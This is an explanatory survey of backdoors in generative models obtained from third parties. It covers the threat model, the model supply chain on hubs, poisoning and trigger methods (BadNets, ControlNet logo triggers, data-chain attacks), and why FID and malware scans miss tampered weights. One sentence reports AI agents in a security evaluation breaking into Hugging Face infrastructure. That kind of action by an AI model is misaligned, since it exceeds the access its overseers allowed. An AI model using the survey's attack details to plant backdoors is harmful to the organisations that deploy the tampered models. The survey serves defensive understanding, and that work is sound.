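# Backdoors in generative models trained by third parties: the threat, the supply chain and the checks

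## Generators, backdoors and how each is measured

A generator is a trained model, almost always a neural network, that turns an input into an image, a sound or text. The input may be random numbers, a written prompt or both. Many organisations do not train their own generators but get them from a supplier, meaning anyone who trains, alters or distributes the model. A dishonest supplier can deliver a generator that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces outputs the supplier has chosen when given a secret input. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the secret input its trigger. The recipient, the organisation deciding whether to use the model, sees only the normal behaviour unless it finds the trigger or another trace of the tampering.

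### Four kinds of generator

In the simplest case, a generator is a function G whose input is a list of random numbers, called the latent input z. The user draws z from a fixed sampling distribution, usually a standard normal, in which each number comes independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The output is a data point, such as a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is a list of about three million numbers. Training aims to make G(z) follow the distribution of the real data when z follows the sampling distribution (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021, *The Devil is in the GAN*). The smaller test models in that paper take 100 random numbers as input. Every possible z has an output, and users see only a minute share of these outputs.

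The generative adversarial network, or GAN, reaches this aim through a contest between two networks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the second network, the discriminator D, to the police. D receives a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pursues

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

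by alternating between the two: an update that makes D better at telling real from generated samples, then an update that makes G's samples harder to tell apart. In the ideal game the generator ends up reproducing the data distribution exactly and D outputs one half everywhere. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the classical convergence guarantees fail once both players are neural networks. An honestly trained GAN is therefore only approximately right, and a recipient has no exact standard of correct behaviour to hold a delivered one against. Sampling is quick: draw z, pass it through G once. The discriminator plays no part.

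A variational autoencoder also ends with a function from z to data, but the training has no contest in it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, train two networks together. An encoder takes a real example x and outputs a distribution over latent inputs that could have produced it; a decoder takes a latent input and outputs a distribution over data. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

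The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing x from its encoding. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalise the encoder when its output distribution departs from p(z), a standard normal. Because of this penalty, a user can later draw z from the standard normal and run only the decoder, which then serves as the generator.

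Diffusion models work by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a training image x₀, pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mix in random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The factor ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows, so an early step leaves the image nearly intact and the last leaves almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and is trained to predict the noise ε, with the squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the user starts from pure noise of the same size and works backwards through all 1,000 steps. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except for the final one, adds a little fresh noise. A GAN, by contrast, takes in random noise only once. Text-to-image systems also take a prompt as input.

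A language model has no latent vector at all. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show how a common method builds them by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair: in the string "abcababc" the pair "ab" becomes a new symbol d, which gives "dcddc", and then "dc" becomes e, which gives "ede". Applied to English, the method yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the earlier ones, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

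$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that came next in the training text get high probability. To generate text, the software either draws the next token at random from the predicted probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it, and repeats (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). The input is the prompt, and in many applications outsiders write part of it, which makes it easy to insert a trigger.

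### Backdoors, from classifiers to generators

The threat first attracted attention in classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the network's structure, gets back the trained weights and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The trainer wants the network to pass that test but misbehave on any input with a secret property.

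Gu and colleagues' first demonstration was a handwritten-digit classifier whose trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. The attacker, who trained the network, added marked digits with false labels to the training data and left the network's structure unchanged. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell. The network gave the attacker's chosen label for at least 99.91% of marked digits.

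The second case was a detector of American traffic signs, with a square yellow sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stickered stop sign near the researchers' office. A validation set of clean images, however large, cannot expose the backdoor because none of the images contains the trigger.

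Retraining did not remove the backdoor either, though it made the effect far weaker. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a tampered network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of an untampered equivalent. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the untampered network.

Only some of this carries over to generators. Unlike a photo of a stop sign, which has a correct label, a latent input has no correct output. If a portrait generator turns some z into a man with glasses, there is no standard by which it should have produced a woman with a hat. A prompt narrows the possibilities, but many different pictures still satisfy it. The recipient therefore has no counterpart to the accuracy threshold in *BadNets*. Rawat and colleagues observe that the familiar notions of confidence, generalisation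 and overfitting do not apply in their usual sense to these models. The recipient can only look at samples or compare a large batch of them with real data.

The trigger can also be harder to see than a sticker on a sign. A triggering z may look like any other list of random numbers, and few users inspect those.

A tampered generator gives the attacker much more choice of output than a tampered classifier, because it can produce anything that fits the output format rather than only a wrong class from a fixed list. The target may be one fixed image or a distribution of outputs. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model for dinosaur cartoons that produces offensive images when triggered. A less obvious example is a generator of anonymised records that outputs real personal information when triggered. These records can look just like legitimate ones, so a person reading one might notice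 nothing. Two terms describe how well such an attack succeeds. Target fidelity is how closely triggered outputs match what the attacker wanted, and attack stealth is how closely all other outputs match those of an untampered model.

### Malicious files and poisoned data

Two other dangers often go by the same name, and they call for different checks.

Malicious code in a model file is a separate threat from a backdoor in the weights. Some formats for storing models, including Python's pickle format, can carry executable instructions alongside the numbers, and these run when the recipient's software opens the file. The attack targets the computer and needs neither a trigger nor any output from the model. Scanning the file for malware helps against this, and using a format that can hold only numbers helps more. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights, which consists of ordinary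 numbers, so a file that passes every malware scan can still contain a tampered generator.

The other is poisoning of public data by an outsider who plants material on the open web in the hope that a model's developer will collect it. The supplier may be honest, and a victim too. The outsider is much weaker than a dishonest supplier. Gu and colleagues note that earlier research on poisoning usually let the attacker influence a fixed share of the training data and nothing else. Their own attacker runs the training and may change any part of it, or even set weights by hand. They describe an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues on a model that many users train jointly. Poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, but an ordinary validation test would probably have revealed the damage. An attacker who controls the whole training process can aim for a model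 that passes the test.

The two threats are easy to confuse because the trainer in *BadNets* also poisons data, though it is data the trainer already controls. When poisoning by an outsider succeeds, it also leaves a backdoor in the weights, so inspecting the finished model is relevant in both cases. However, even good evidence that a supplier is honest does little to show that nobody tampered with the web pages it collected.

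### What the recipient can see

How a recipient can inspect a model depends on their access to it. With white-box access, the recipient can read the model's weights and structure, for example after downloading the files. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Customers usually have black-box access when the supplier runs the model on its own servers.

Rawat and colleagues describe a crude attack in which the supplier adds a second generator to a clean one, with a switch that selects the second when the trigger arrives. Ordinary inputs still produce exactly the clean generator's outputs, so sampling with them cannot reveal the backdoor, but anyone who can inspect the model's structure will easily find the extra branch. The paper's proposed defences therefore all assume white-box access. That access is necessary against such an attack, but it does not make the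 weights intelligible, so a subtler attacker can leave the structure unchanged and hide the behaviour in the existing weights.

### Two ways to measure a difference

Research on these attacks relies heavily on two measures, one for comparing individual outputs and one for comparing large collections of images.

Squared-error distance is calculated by subtracting each number in one output from the matching number in the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. For example, two four-pixel images with brightness values (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1, 0.8) differ by 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The distance does not reflect what the images show. Stripes of (0, 1, 0, 1) and the same stripes shifted by one pixel, (1, 0, 1, 0), are at distance 4, the largest possible for four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, although a person would call them the same pattern.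 The total also grows with the number of pixels, so values for different image sizes are not comparable.

Rawat and colleagues use it in two ways. The distance between the triggered output and the attacker's target image measures target fidelity. The average distance between the tampered and original generators' outputs, over many ordinary latent inputs, measures attack stealth. In one of their attacks on a generator of handwritten digits, with a cartoon devil's face as the target, the first distance was 0.008 and the second was 0.110. In a million samples, the original generator came no closer to the devil's face than about 1,820. A recipient normally cannot compute either measure, because target fidelity requires the trigger and the target, and attack stealth requires the original generator.

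The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is within the recipient's reach, provided it has suitable real images for comparison. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. They pass both sets through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and take from one of its last layers a list of numbers that summarises the content of each image. For each set they compute the mean m and the covariance C of these lists, which records how the numbers vary and vary together. With the subscript w for the real images, the formula is

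$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

Suppose each image were summarised by a single number, with mean 0 and variance 1 for real images and mean 1 and variance 4 for generated ones. The first term of the FID, the squared difference between the means, is 1. The second term, which compares the variances, is 4 + 1 − 2√4 = 1. The FID is therefore 2. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and variance would score 0.

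Small differences in FID mean little unless the measurements are otherwise identical. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for their best model when they compare its samples with the training images, and 5.24 when they compare them with held-out test images. FID also works only for images, so Heusel and colleagues had to compare the frequencies of short character sequences for text.

FID has a more basic weakness as a test for backdoors because it averages over all the samples. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises when foreign images contaminate a set of faces, but the smallest contamination they tried was 25%. If the foreign images in the one-number example are 10 units from the real mean, 25% contamination shifts the mean by 2.5 and adds 6.25 to the first term, while one foreign image in a million adds a ten-billionth. A well-made backdoor may contribute no images to the 50,000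 samples that Heusel and colleagues used, because nobody supplies the trigger while computing the score. The tampered digit generator with the devil's face had an FID of 7.04, slightly better than the untampered generator's 7.68.

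## Why organisations use generators trained by others

Training a generator takes computing power, data and expertise, and many organisations are short of at least one. As an example of the computing power needed, Rawat and colleagues cite StyleGAN, a GAN for high-resolution portraits from the late 2010s. Training it took up to 40 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 40 days. At an assumed rent of two dollars per processor-hour, that would cost up to 1,920 dollars. Few companies would have to outsource training at that price, but it covers only one successful run. Rawat and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to train and say that it often takes an expert to get a usable result.

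Newer generators can cost far more. Hugging Face (2026) runs the best-known model hub, a public site for sharing trained models. Its March 2026 review of the platform put the cost of open models, whose weights anyone can download, at a tenth to a thousandth of the cost of the largest developers' flagship models. If a flagship model cost a hypothetical one billion dollars, the open models would cost between one million and 100 million dollars, which is still too much for most organisations that want a generator for a single purpose.

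Data can be the harder obstacle. Hugging Face hosted over 500,000 public datasets in 2025, but an insurer that needs photographs of damaged roofs may find nothing suitable among them. Rawat and colleagues list data augmentation, which means producing artificial examples to enlarge a training set, among the common uses of generators. An organisation that wants a generator for this purpose already has too little data, so it would struggle to train one itself.

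Organisations that could afford to train a model often download one instead. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, and start-ups often use open models as default components. Hugging Face argues that firms relying only on closed systems often pay more and have less freedom to adapt them, though it has an interest in that conclusion. Governments have another reason to use open models, because they can run them on domestic hardware and adapt them to local data under their own laws. A lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the typical download, since the median downloaded model had only 406 million weights in 2025 (the mean was 20.8 billion).

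### Commissioned training and finished models

The customer in *BadNets* commissioned its network. Such a customer knows who the supplier is and can negotiate a contract before the work starts that requires the supplier to use the customer's data, keep intermediate versions of the model and hand over training records. However, the supplier also knows the customer, so a dishonest supplier can choose the output that would harm that customer most.

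An organisation that downloads a finished model has no such leverage. Rawat and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a tampered generator to a public collection under a standard open-source licence. Such licences do not normally require the uploader to supply evidence about the training. The attacker may not know who will use the model, but one upload can reach many organisations. Many people have tried a popular model, which helps against crude faults but hardly at all against a backdoor.

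The two arrangements can overlap when a contractor adapts a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. The customer then depends on developers whom its contract does not mention. The start-up Thinking Machines, for example, built all the model options in its Tinker product on open weights.

### From base training to download

Many downloaded models are the work of several parties. Base training, the long first run on a large body of general data, produces the starting weights. Other people then adapt, combine or compress those weights, and each has a chance to tamper with the model.

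| Step | Who can alter the weights | What the next party receives |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | The developer, its staff and whoever runs its computers | Weights, structure and a description, but seldom all the data or training records |
| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuner, who can change every weight | A full new set of weights, usually with the name of the base model |
| Adapter | The adapter's author, by adding weights | A small extra file to use with an unchanged base model |
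| Merging | Whoever merges the models, and everyone who supplied a component | One set of weights and, at best, the merger's own list of components |
| Quantisation | Whoever converts the file | Rounded weights that match no earlier file |
| Upload | The uploader, anyone who takes over the account, and the hub's operator | A name, a description, popularity figures and scan results |
| Download | Anyone who can overwrite the recipient's stored copy | A file with whatever history the uploader chose to give |

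Someone in the middle of this chain needs far fewer resources than the original developer. Rawat and colleagues note that tampering with a finished generator takes less computing and skill than training a tampered one from scratch, and may take no training data. Even StyleGAN took only modest effort to tamper with. For language models, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites BadLlama, a project that stripped an open model of its safety training for under 200 dollars. That budget gives an idea of how cheaply an outsider can change a large model's behaviour, although BadLlama was not a hidden backdoor.

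Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. If the base model is public, the recipient can subtract its weights from the new ones,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

and see how far each weight moved. Some detection methods start from this difference. It is of little use against a backdoor that was already in the base model, because whatever the fine-tuner left unchanged cancels out in the subtraction.

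An inherited backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a test of this on language models that act as agents. The researchers implanted a backdoor by poisoning a quarter of the training examples for one set of tasks and half for another. They then fine-tuned the models on entirely clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The models at first became better at their legitimate tasks and still kept the malicious behaviour. These poisoning rates are high, so a backdoor implanted with a smaller share of poisoned examples might not last as well.

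An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged and supplies a separate correction that is added to them. In LoRA, the common low-rank form, a layer with weight matrix W behaves as if its weights were W + BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of eight, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Adapters are therefore quick to train and easy to share. A recipient who confirms that the base model's file is genuine still has not checked the adapter.

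Merging combines several models or adapters without further training, for instance by averaging their weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier research in which backdoored adapters spread through merges and re-uploads. The person merging them may not know about the backdoor. Averaging two versions of the same base model equally halves a malicious change to the weights of one version, and the backdoor may or may not still work.

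Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because the rounding changes almost every number, the new file won't match the original, whether or not the converter tampered with the model. If the converter disclosed the exact method, a recipient can check the file by repeating the conversion. Otherwise, the recipient has to trust the converter.

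Many of the people who convert models are private individuals. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups focused on quantising, adapting and redistributing other people's models. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found that files in GGUF, a popular format for quantised language models, circulate unsigned, with no record of how they were built or who has handled them. Hubs offer signing, which ties a file to its publisher, but few publishers use it.

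### The hubs in 2026

The supply of models has grown quickly. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 752,269 models on Hugging Face on 6 July 2024. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, about 2,500 a day.

theCUBE Research does not name the studies behind its figures. One of them agrees with a number that Constellation Research quotes from a report by Hugging Face itself: the hub holds 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The third-largest source of derivatives in that report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune builds. A converter in the middle of the chain can thus become a starting point for thousands of other models.

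These totals cover models of every kind, not only generators. One non-generator, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

A small share of models accounts for most downloads. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and Hugging Face's March review found that 200 models made up 49.6%. theCUBE Research also reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads each, but Hugging Face's review put that share at about half, so the number of rarely downloaded models is uncertain. An organisation that picks an obscure derivative may be the only one to examine it seriously.

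### Fake repositories and lookalike names

High download counts do not show that a model is safe either. In May 2026 a fake version of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's first-hand account, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), dates the discovery to 7 May. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

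The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, so the download count can't be used to estimate the number of victims. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits.

HiddenLayer also found six related repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April with a nearly identical script. Their names were based on those of well-known models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Five advertised GGUF files, one of them for a merged model, so they resembled the community conversions that many users routinely download.

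Software registries try to catch impostors by looking for package names that differ slightly from popular ones. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming habits on model hubs, explains why this works less well for models. Small variations are normal in model names, so a filter built for ordinary software will miss some impostors. In the Privacy Filter case, the attackers used the same model name under a different account name.

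The naming study reported no known lookalike attack on a model hub, but there has since been one, the 2026 case. The study also suggested that hubs could automatically check whether a model's structure matches its name, partly to find backdoors. Such a check would catch a mislabelled model but miss a copy of the genuine model with altered weights, because the copy would have the same structure.

### Malicious code and altered weights

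The Privacy Filter attack relied on malicious code, and HiddenLayer describes no change to any model's weights. The larger published counts also concern malicious code rather than changed weights. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million examined. Another firm, JFrog, had found over 100 models that could run code of the attacker's choice. The article calls some of these "backdoors", meaning code that opens the user's computer to an intruder. Some flags are false alarms, and the article credits a newer JFrog tool with eliminating 96% of them.

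*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malware samples that its authors found and reported to Hugging Face. One gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

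None of these incidents involved a backdoor in the weights, and nobody appears to have documented one in a generator outside research. This is only weak evidence that none is in circulation, because the hubs' routine scans are not designed to find one. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes a test in which researchers uploaded several tampered language models to Hugging Face and removed them afterwards. The researchers hid the malicious behaviour in the chat template, the text that arranges a conversation before the model reads it, and left the weights unchanged. The platform checked for known malware, unsafe loading instructions, suspicious file structures and vulnerable program code, and it raised no flag for the one model whose scan result was published. These checks would presumably have missed altered weights as well.

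Rawat and colleagues detected backdoors in their own test generators by combining several kinds of inspection. *Model-as-a-Trojan* therefore generalises too far when it claims that no scanner can recognise backdoor behaviour in the weights before the trigger appears.

Criminals may also have had little reason to backdoor generators. Malware can deliver passwords within minutes, whereas a backdoored generator benefits an attacker only if they can supply the trigger or gain something when the hidden output is revealed. A thief would normally choose malware, but a supplier who wants to discredit a particular customer might choose a backdoor.

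## What a dishonest supplier could want and what it must control

Rawat and colleagues gave the formal account of these attacks in a 2021 paper, and a shorter version appeared at a security conference in 2022. Their threat model describes what a dishonest supplier wants from a tampered generator and how much influence the supplier has over the generator's inputs after delivery. That influence matters to the recipient because the same backdoor can be nearly harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another.

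### The attacker's two aims

Write G* for the tampered generator. The attacker chooses a trigger distribution over inputs and a target distribution over outputs, and wants

$$G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \quad \text{for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}},$$

$$G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \quad \text{for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}},$$

where ∼ means "follows the distribution". The first line is target fidelity and the second is attack stealth. In the simplest attack, the trigger distribution contains a single vector and the target distribution a single image. In practice, the attacker only has to meet the second line about as well as an honest supplier would.

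Proposition 1 in the paper gives two conditions that any such attack must meet. They concern the support of a distribution, written supp, which is roughly the set of values it can produce:

$$|\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{trigger}}| \;\ge\; |\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{target}}|,$$

$$\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{target}} \cap \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{data}} = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\text{sample}}(\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{trigger}}) = 0.$$

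The first condition is that there must be at least as many triggers as target outputs. A generator is a function, so the same input always gives the same output, and three triggers can produce at most three different images. This also holds for a diffusion model that draws fresh noise at every step, if all of that noise counts as input. An attacker who wants an unlimited number of different target images therefore needs as many triggers.

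The second condition applies when the target outputs could never occur in the legitimate data, such as offensive images from a generator of dinosaur cartoons. Ordinary sampling must then have zero probability of hitting a trigger. If one draw in 10,000 hit a trigger, ordinary users would occasionally get an offensive image. The legitimate data contain none, so the attack would fail the stealth requirement.

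The trigger can look like an ordinary sample even though it has zero probability of being drawn, because a standard normal distribution gives zero probability to every individual vector. In practice, the probability of setting off the backdoor by chance is slightly above zero, because computers round numbers and inputs very close to the trigger also tend to produce something like the target.

The second condition does not apply when target outputs could also be legitimate. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator of supposedly de-biased data that, when triggered, produces data biased against a disadvantaged group. Any single record might be unobjectionable, so such outputs can appear in ordinary use without revealing the attack. In other cases both conditions are necessary, but neither guarantees that an attacker can train such a network.

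### How much of the input the attacker controls

An insider at the recipient, or a customer of a service that accepts raw latent inputs, may control all of z. This attacker can produce the target whenever they want, even with a trigger that would never arise in ordinary sampling. Rawat and colleagues tested a trigger in which all 100 numbers equalled 100, although a standard normal rarely yields a number above 4. If the target is a class of outputs, the attacker can generate as many different examples as they want. For instance, they could keep extracting new records from a generator that secretly reproduces real personal records.

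A supplier can trigger a backdoor by controlling only part of the input. In another experiment, Rawat and colleagues made a generator of handwritten digits draw a devil's face whenever the first 50 of its 100 input numbers were zero, whatever the other 50 were. Their two methods produced faces at average squared distances of 7.8 and 22.7 from the target image. Both distances are larger than with a single-vector trigger, but far smaller than for any of the million samples from the honest generator.

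A more practical example is an attack on ControlNet, an add-on to diffusion models that lets the user guide the generated image with a second picture, such as an outline drawing. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, trained ControlNets on 1,000 images. In some of the training pairs, they put a company logo in the outline and replaced the image with an explicit picture. When they poisoned 5% of the pairs this way, the logo produced the explicit picture in 74% to 100% of tests, depending on the dataset and the underlying model. At 1%, the range was 64% to 98%. These figures are rough, since each comes from only 100 test images, and for one combination of dataset and model the attack succeeded more often at 1% than at 5%.

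The attack left the underlying diffusion model as its developer had released it, and was designed to work whatever the prompt said. Lapid and Dubin counted over 1,100 ControlNets on Hugging Face, where anyone could upload one with little or no verification. If a recipient lets customers upload guide pictures, an attacker can trigger the attack just by uploading one with the logo in the corner. The recipient can weaken the attack by reducing the ControlNet's influence on the image. The explicit outputs almost disappeared when the researchers set that influence below 0.4, on a scale they ran up to 1, but the recipient would also lose much of the guidance it wanted.

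Knowing the random seed gives the attacker less control. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the supplier knows before delivery which vector the recipient will draw, it can make that vector the trigger, and the recipient will produce the target output without any unusual input. Learning this after delivery is much less useful, because the supplier can no longer change the trigger. An attacker who can set the seed, as users of many image tools can, may still be able to choose one that produces the trigger.

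An attacker with no control knows only that the recipient uses the model. They cannot trigger the target output, but they can reveal that it exists or design the generator to do some harm on ordinary inputs. As an example of such a design, Lapid and Dubin cite the Silent Branding Attack, which makes an image model insert a logo into pictures generated from unrelated prompts.

### Harm from the mere possibility

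Rawat and colleagues claim that the mere possibility of a harmful output can damage the recipient. They expect that a compliance officer who learned of the hidden outputs would order the generator shut down and every product made with it examined. If the recipient had used the generator to enlarge a training set, it might have to show that the set contained no target outputs. If it could not, it might have to scrap the resulting applications and notify its customers. This prediction is plausible, but the paper offers no actual case or survey of compliance officers to support it.

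The claim as stated is too broad, because honest generators can produce unwanted outputs too. The honest StyleGAN normally copies one list of 512 numbers to 18 places in its image-making network. Rawat and colleagues supplied 18 different lists instead and made the original network draw a recognisable stop sign, although it was trained on faces. Getting an unwanted output from a text-to-image model is even easier, since a user may only have to ask for an offensive picture. An organisation that rejected every generator capable of producing unwanted outputs could use hardly any large ones.

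However, a backdoor can let someone choose an exact output in advance and have the model produce it through its normal input. When Rawat and colleagues searched the ordinary inputs of the honest digit generator for one that would produce the devil's face, they got no closer than a squared distance of about 821. In a generator they had tampered with by retraining, the same search came within 0.002. Such an output is much harder to excuse than an accident, and it is easy to prove in public because the attacker can publish the trigger for anyone with a copy of the model to run.

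The damage depends on the target output and how the model is used. A hospital would have a serious problem if its generator of artificial patient records turned out to contain real ones, even if nobody had ever triggered the backdoor. A public image service would be harmed less by a backdoor that produces an offensive picture, because users can already get such pictures in other ways. A recipient can limit the damage by recording its seeds or keeping its generated data. Once the trigger or the target is known, it can then check whether the target ever appeared. Without the seeds or the data, it can only argue that the target was unlikely to have appeared.

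### Whether attackers can reach the seed

Much of the research on backdoors in diffusion models places the trigger in the starting noise. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), Aiken, Branco and colleagues argue that such attacks have little practical value, although the attacks succeed nearly every time the trigger is present. The noise comes from a random number generator on the victim's machine, so an attacker who cannot reach the seed cannot insert the trigger, no matter how hard it is to see.

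The objection holds if the recipient runs the model on its own computers, draws its own random numbers and gives outsiders no access to the inputs. Many uses do not meet all three conditions.

A text trigger works even if the recipient of the model chooses the noise at random. If the supplier has tied the backdoor to a word or phrase, the attacker only needs to type it, which anyone can do on a public text-to-image service.

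Insiders can reach the seed, or the noise itself, even when outsiders cannot. Rawat and colleagues mention insiders only briefly and describe no real case. An employee who wanted to embarrass the organisation would usually have simpler ways to do it. The risk is greater when the backdoor gives insiders something they could not otherwise obtain, such as personal records.

A supplier can control the seed through its sample code. Rawat and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish a tampered generator with a short program that shows how to run it and fixes the seed. This would not look odd, since the genuine sample code for StyleGAN also sets the random number generator to a fixed state. A recipient that copies the program into its own system lets the supplier decide which latent inputs the system will draw. The recipient can prevent this by setting its own seeds.

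Even seeds that the recipient draws itself may come from a small range. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) found that the reference code for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose among only 100,000 seeds. Several other popular tools chose among at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion), at least in some configurations. To steal prompts, the researchers first had to recover the seed behind a finished image. They recovered it for about 95% of the images they took from CivitAI, a sharing site, at 140 minutes per seed.

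A small range of seeds weakens the assumption that ordinary sampling never hits the trigger. If a supplier chose as its trigger the starting noise from one of the 100,000 seeds, every image of that size would have a one in 100,000 chance of setting it off by accident, so a busy service would eventually do so. The study does not directly refute Aiken and colleagues, though, because recovering an old seed does not make the next one predictable.

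### Generators used to make training data

An attacker needs no access to the generator after delivery if the recipient uses its outputs to train another model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, demonstrated this with diffusion models that produce pictures for image classifiers. The attacker picks a class, such as golf balls, and adds a faint pattern to the golf-ball pictures in the generator's training data. The label stays correct. In symbols, with y′ for the chosen class and τ for the operation that adds the pattern, the picture xᵢ with label yᵢ becomes

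$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} \tau(x_i) & \text{if } y_i = y', \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The generator learns to include the pattern in its pictures of golf balls. The recipient asks for golf balls by their ordinary name, gets convincing pictures with correct labels, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a golf ball. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will tend to label it a golf ball.

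This attack fits the threat model loosely. The generator has no secret trigger, because an ordinary request releases the hidden behaviour, and the secret input is for the classifier instead. The attack is also slightly less stealthy, because ordinary outputs differ from legitimate data and the attacker relies on nobody noticing.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, so the marked ones made up about 5% of the total. With the most successful pattern, SIG, the classifier assigned 99.6% of marked test pictures to the attacker's class. Four other patterns succeeded 63% to 80% of the time. When only half of the chosen class carried the pattern in the generator's training data, the success rate fell to 76% for SIG and 14% for the weakest pattern. Passing through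 the generator generally degraded finely detailed patterns more than simple ones.

In an accuracy test, the recipient would have seen only that the tampered generator's pictures improved the classifier. A classifier trained on real pictures alone was right on 93.8% of clean test pictures. Adding pictures from an honest generator raised this to 94.5%, and adding pictures from a tampered one raised it to between 94.2% and 94.4%.

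The attack was weaker on larger pictures but took little computing. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the public model Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they say takes about an hour, compared with hundreds of processor-hours to train a similar generator from scratch. Classifiers trained with the fine-tuned model's pictures gave the attacker's answer for 63.7% of pictures marked with SIG and 46.5% of those marked with a more detailed pattern. Plain fine-tuning had achieved only 2.5% with a similar detailed pattern, so the researchers had to modify both the pattern and the training objective.

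Recipients with few real pictures have the most reason to use generated data, and they are exposed too. In a test with five real and 800 generated pictures per class, the generated pictures raised accuracy by more than 10%, and the backdoor still carried over.

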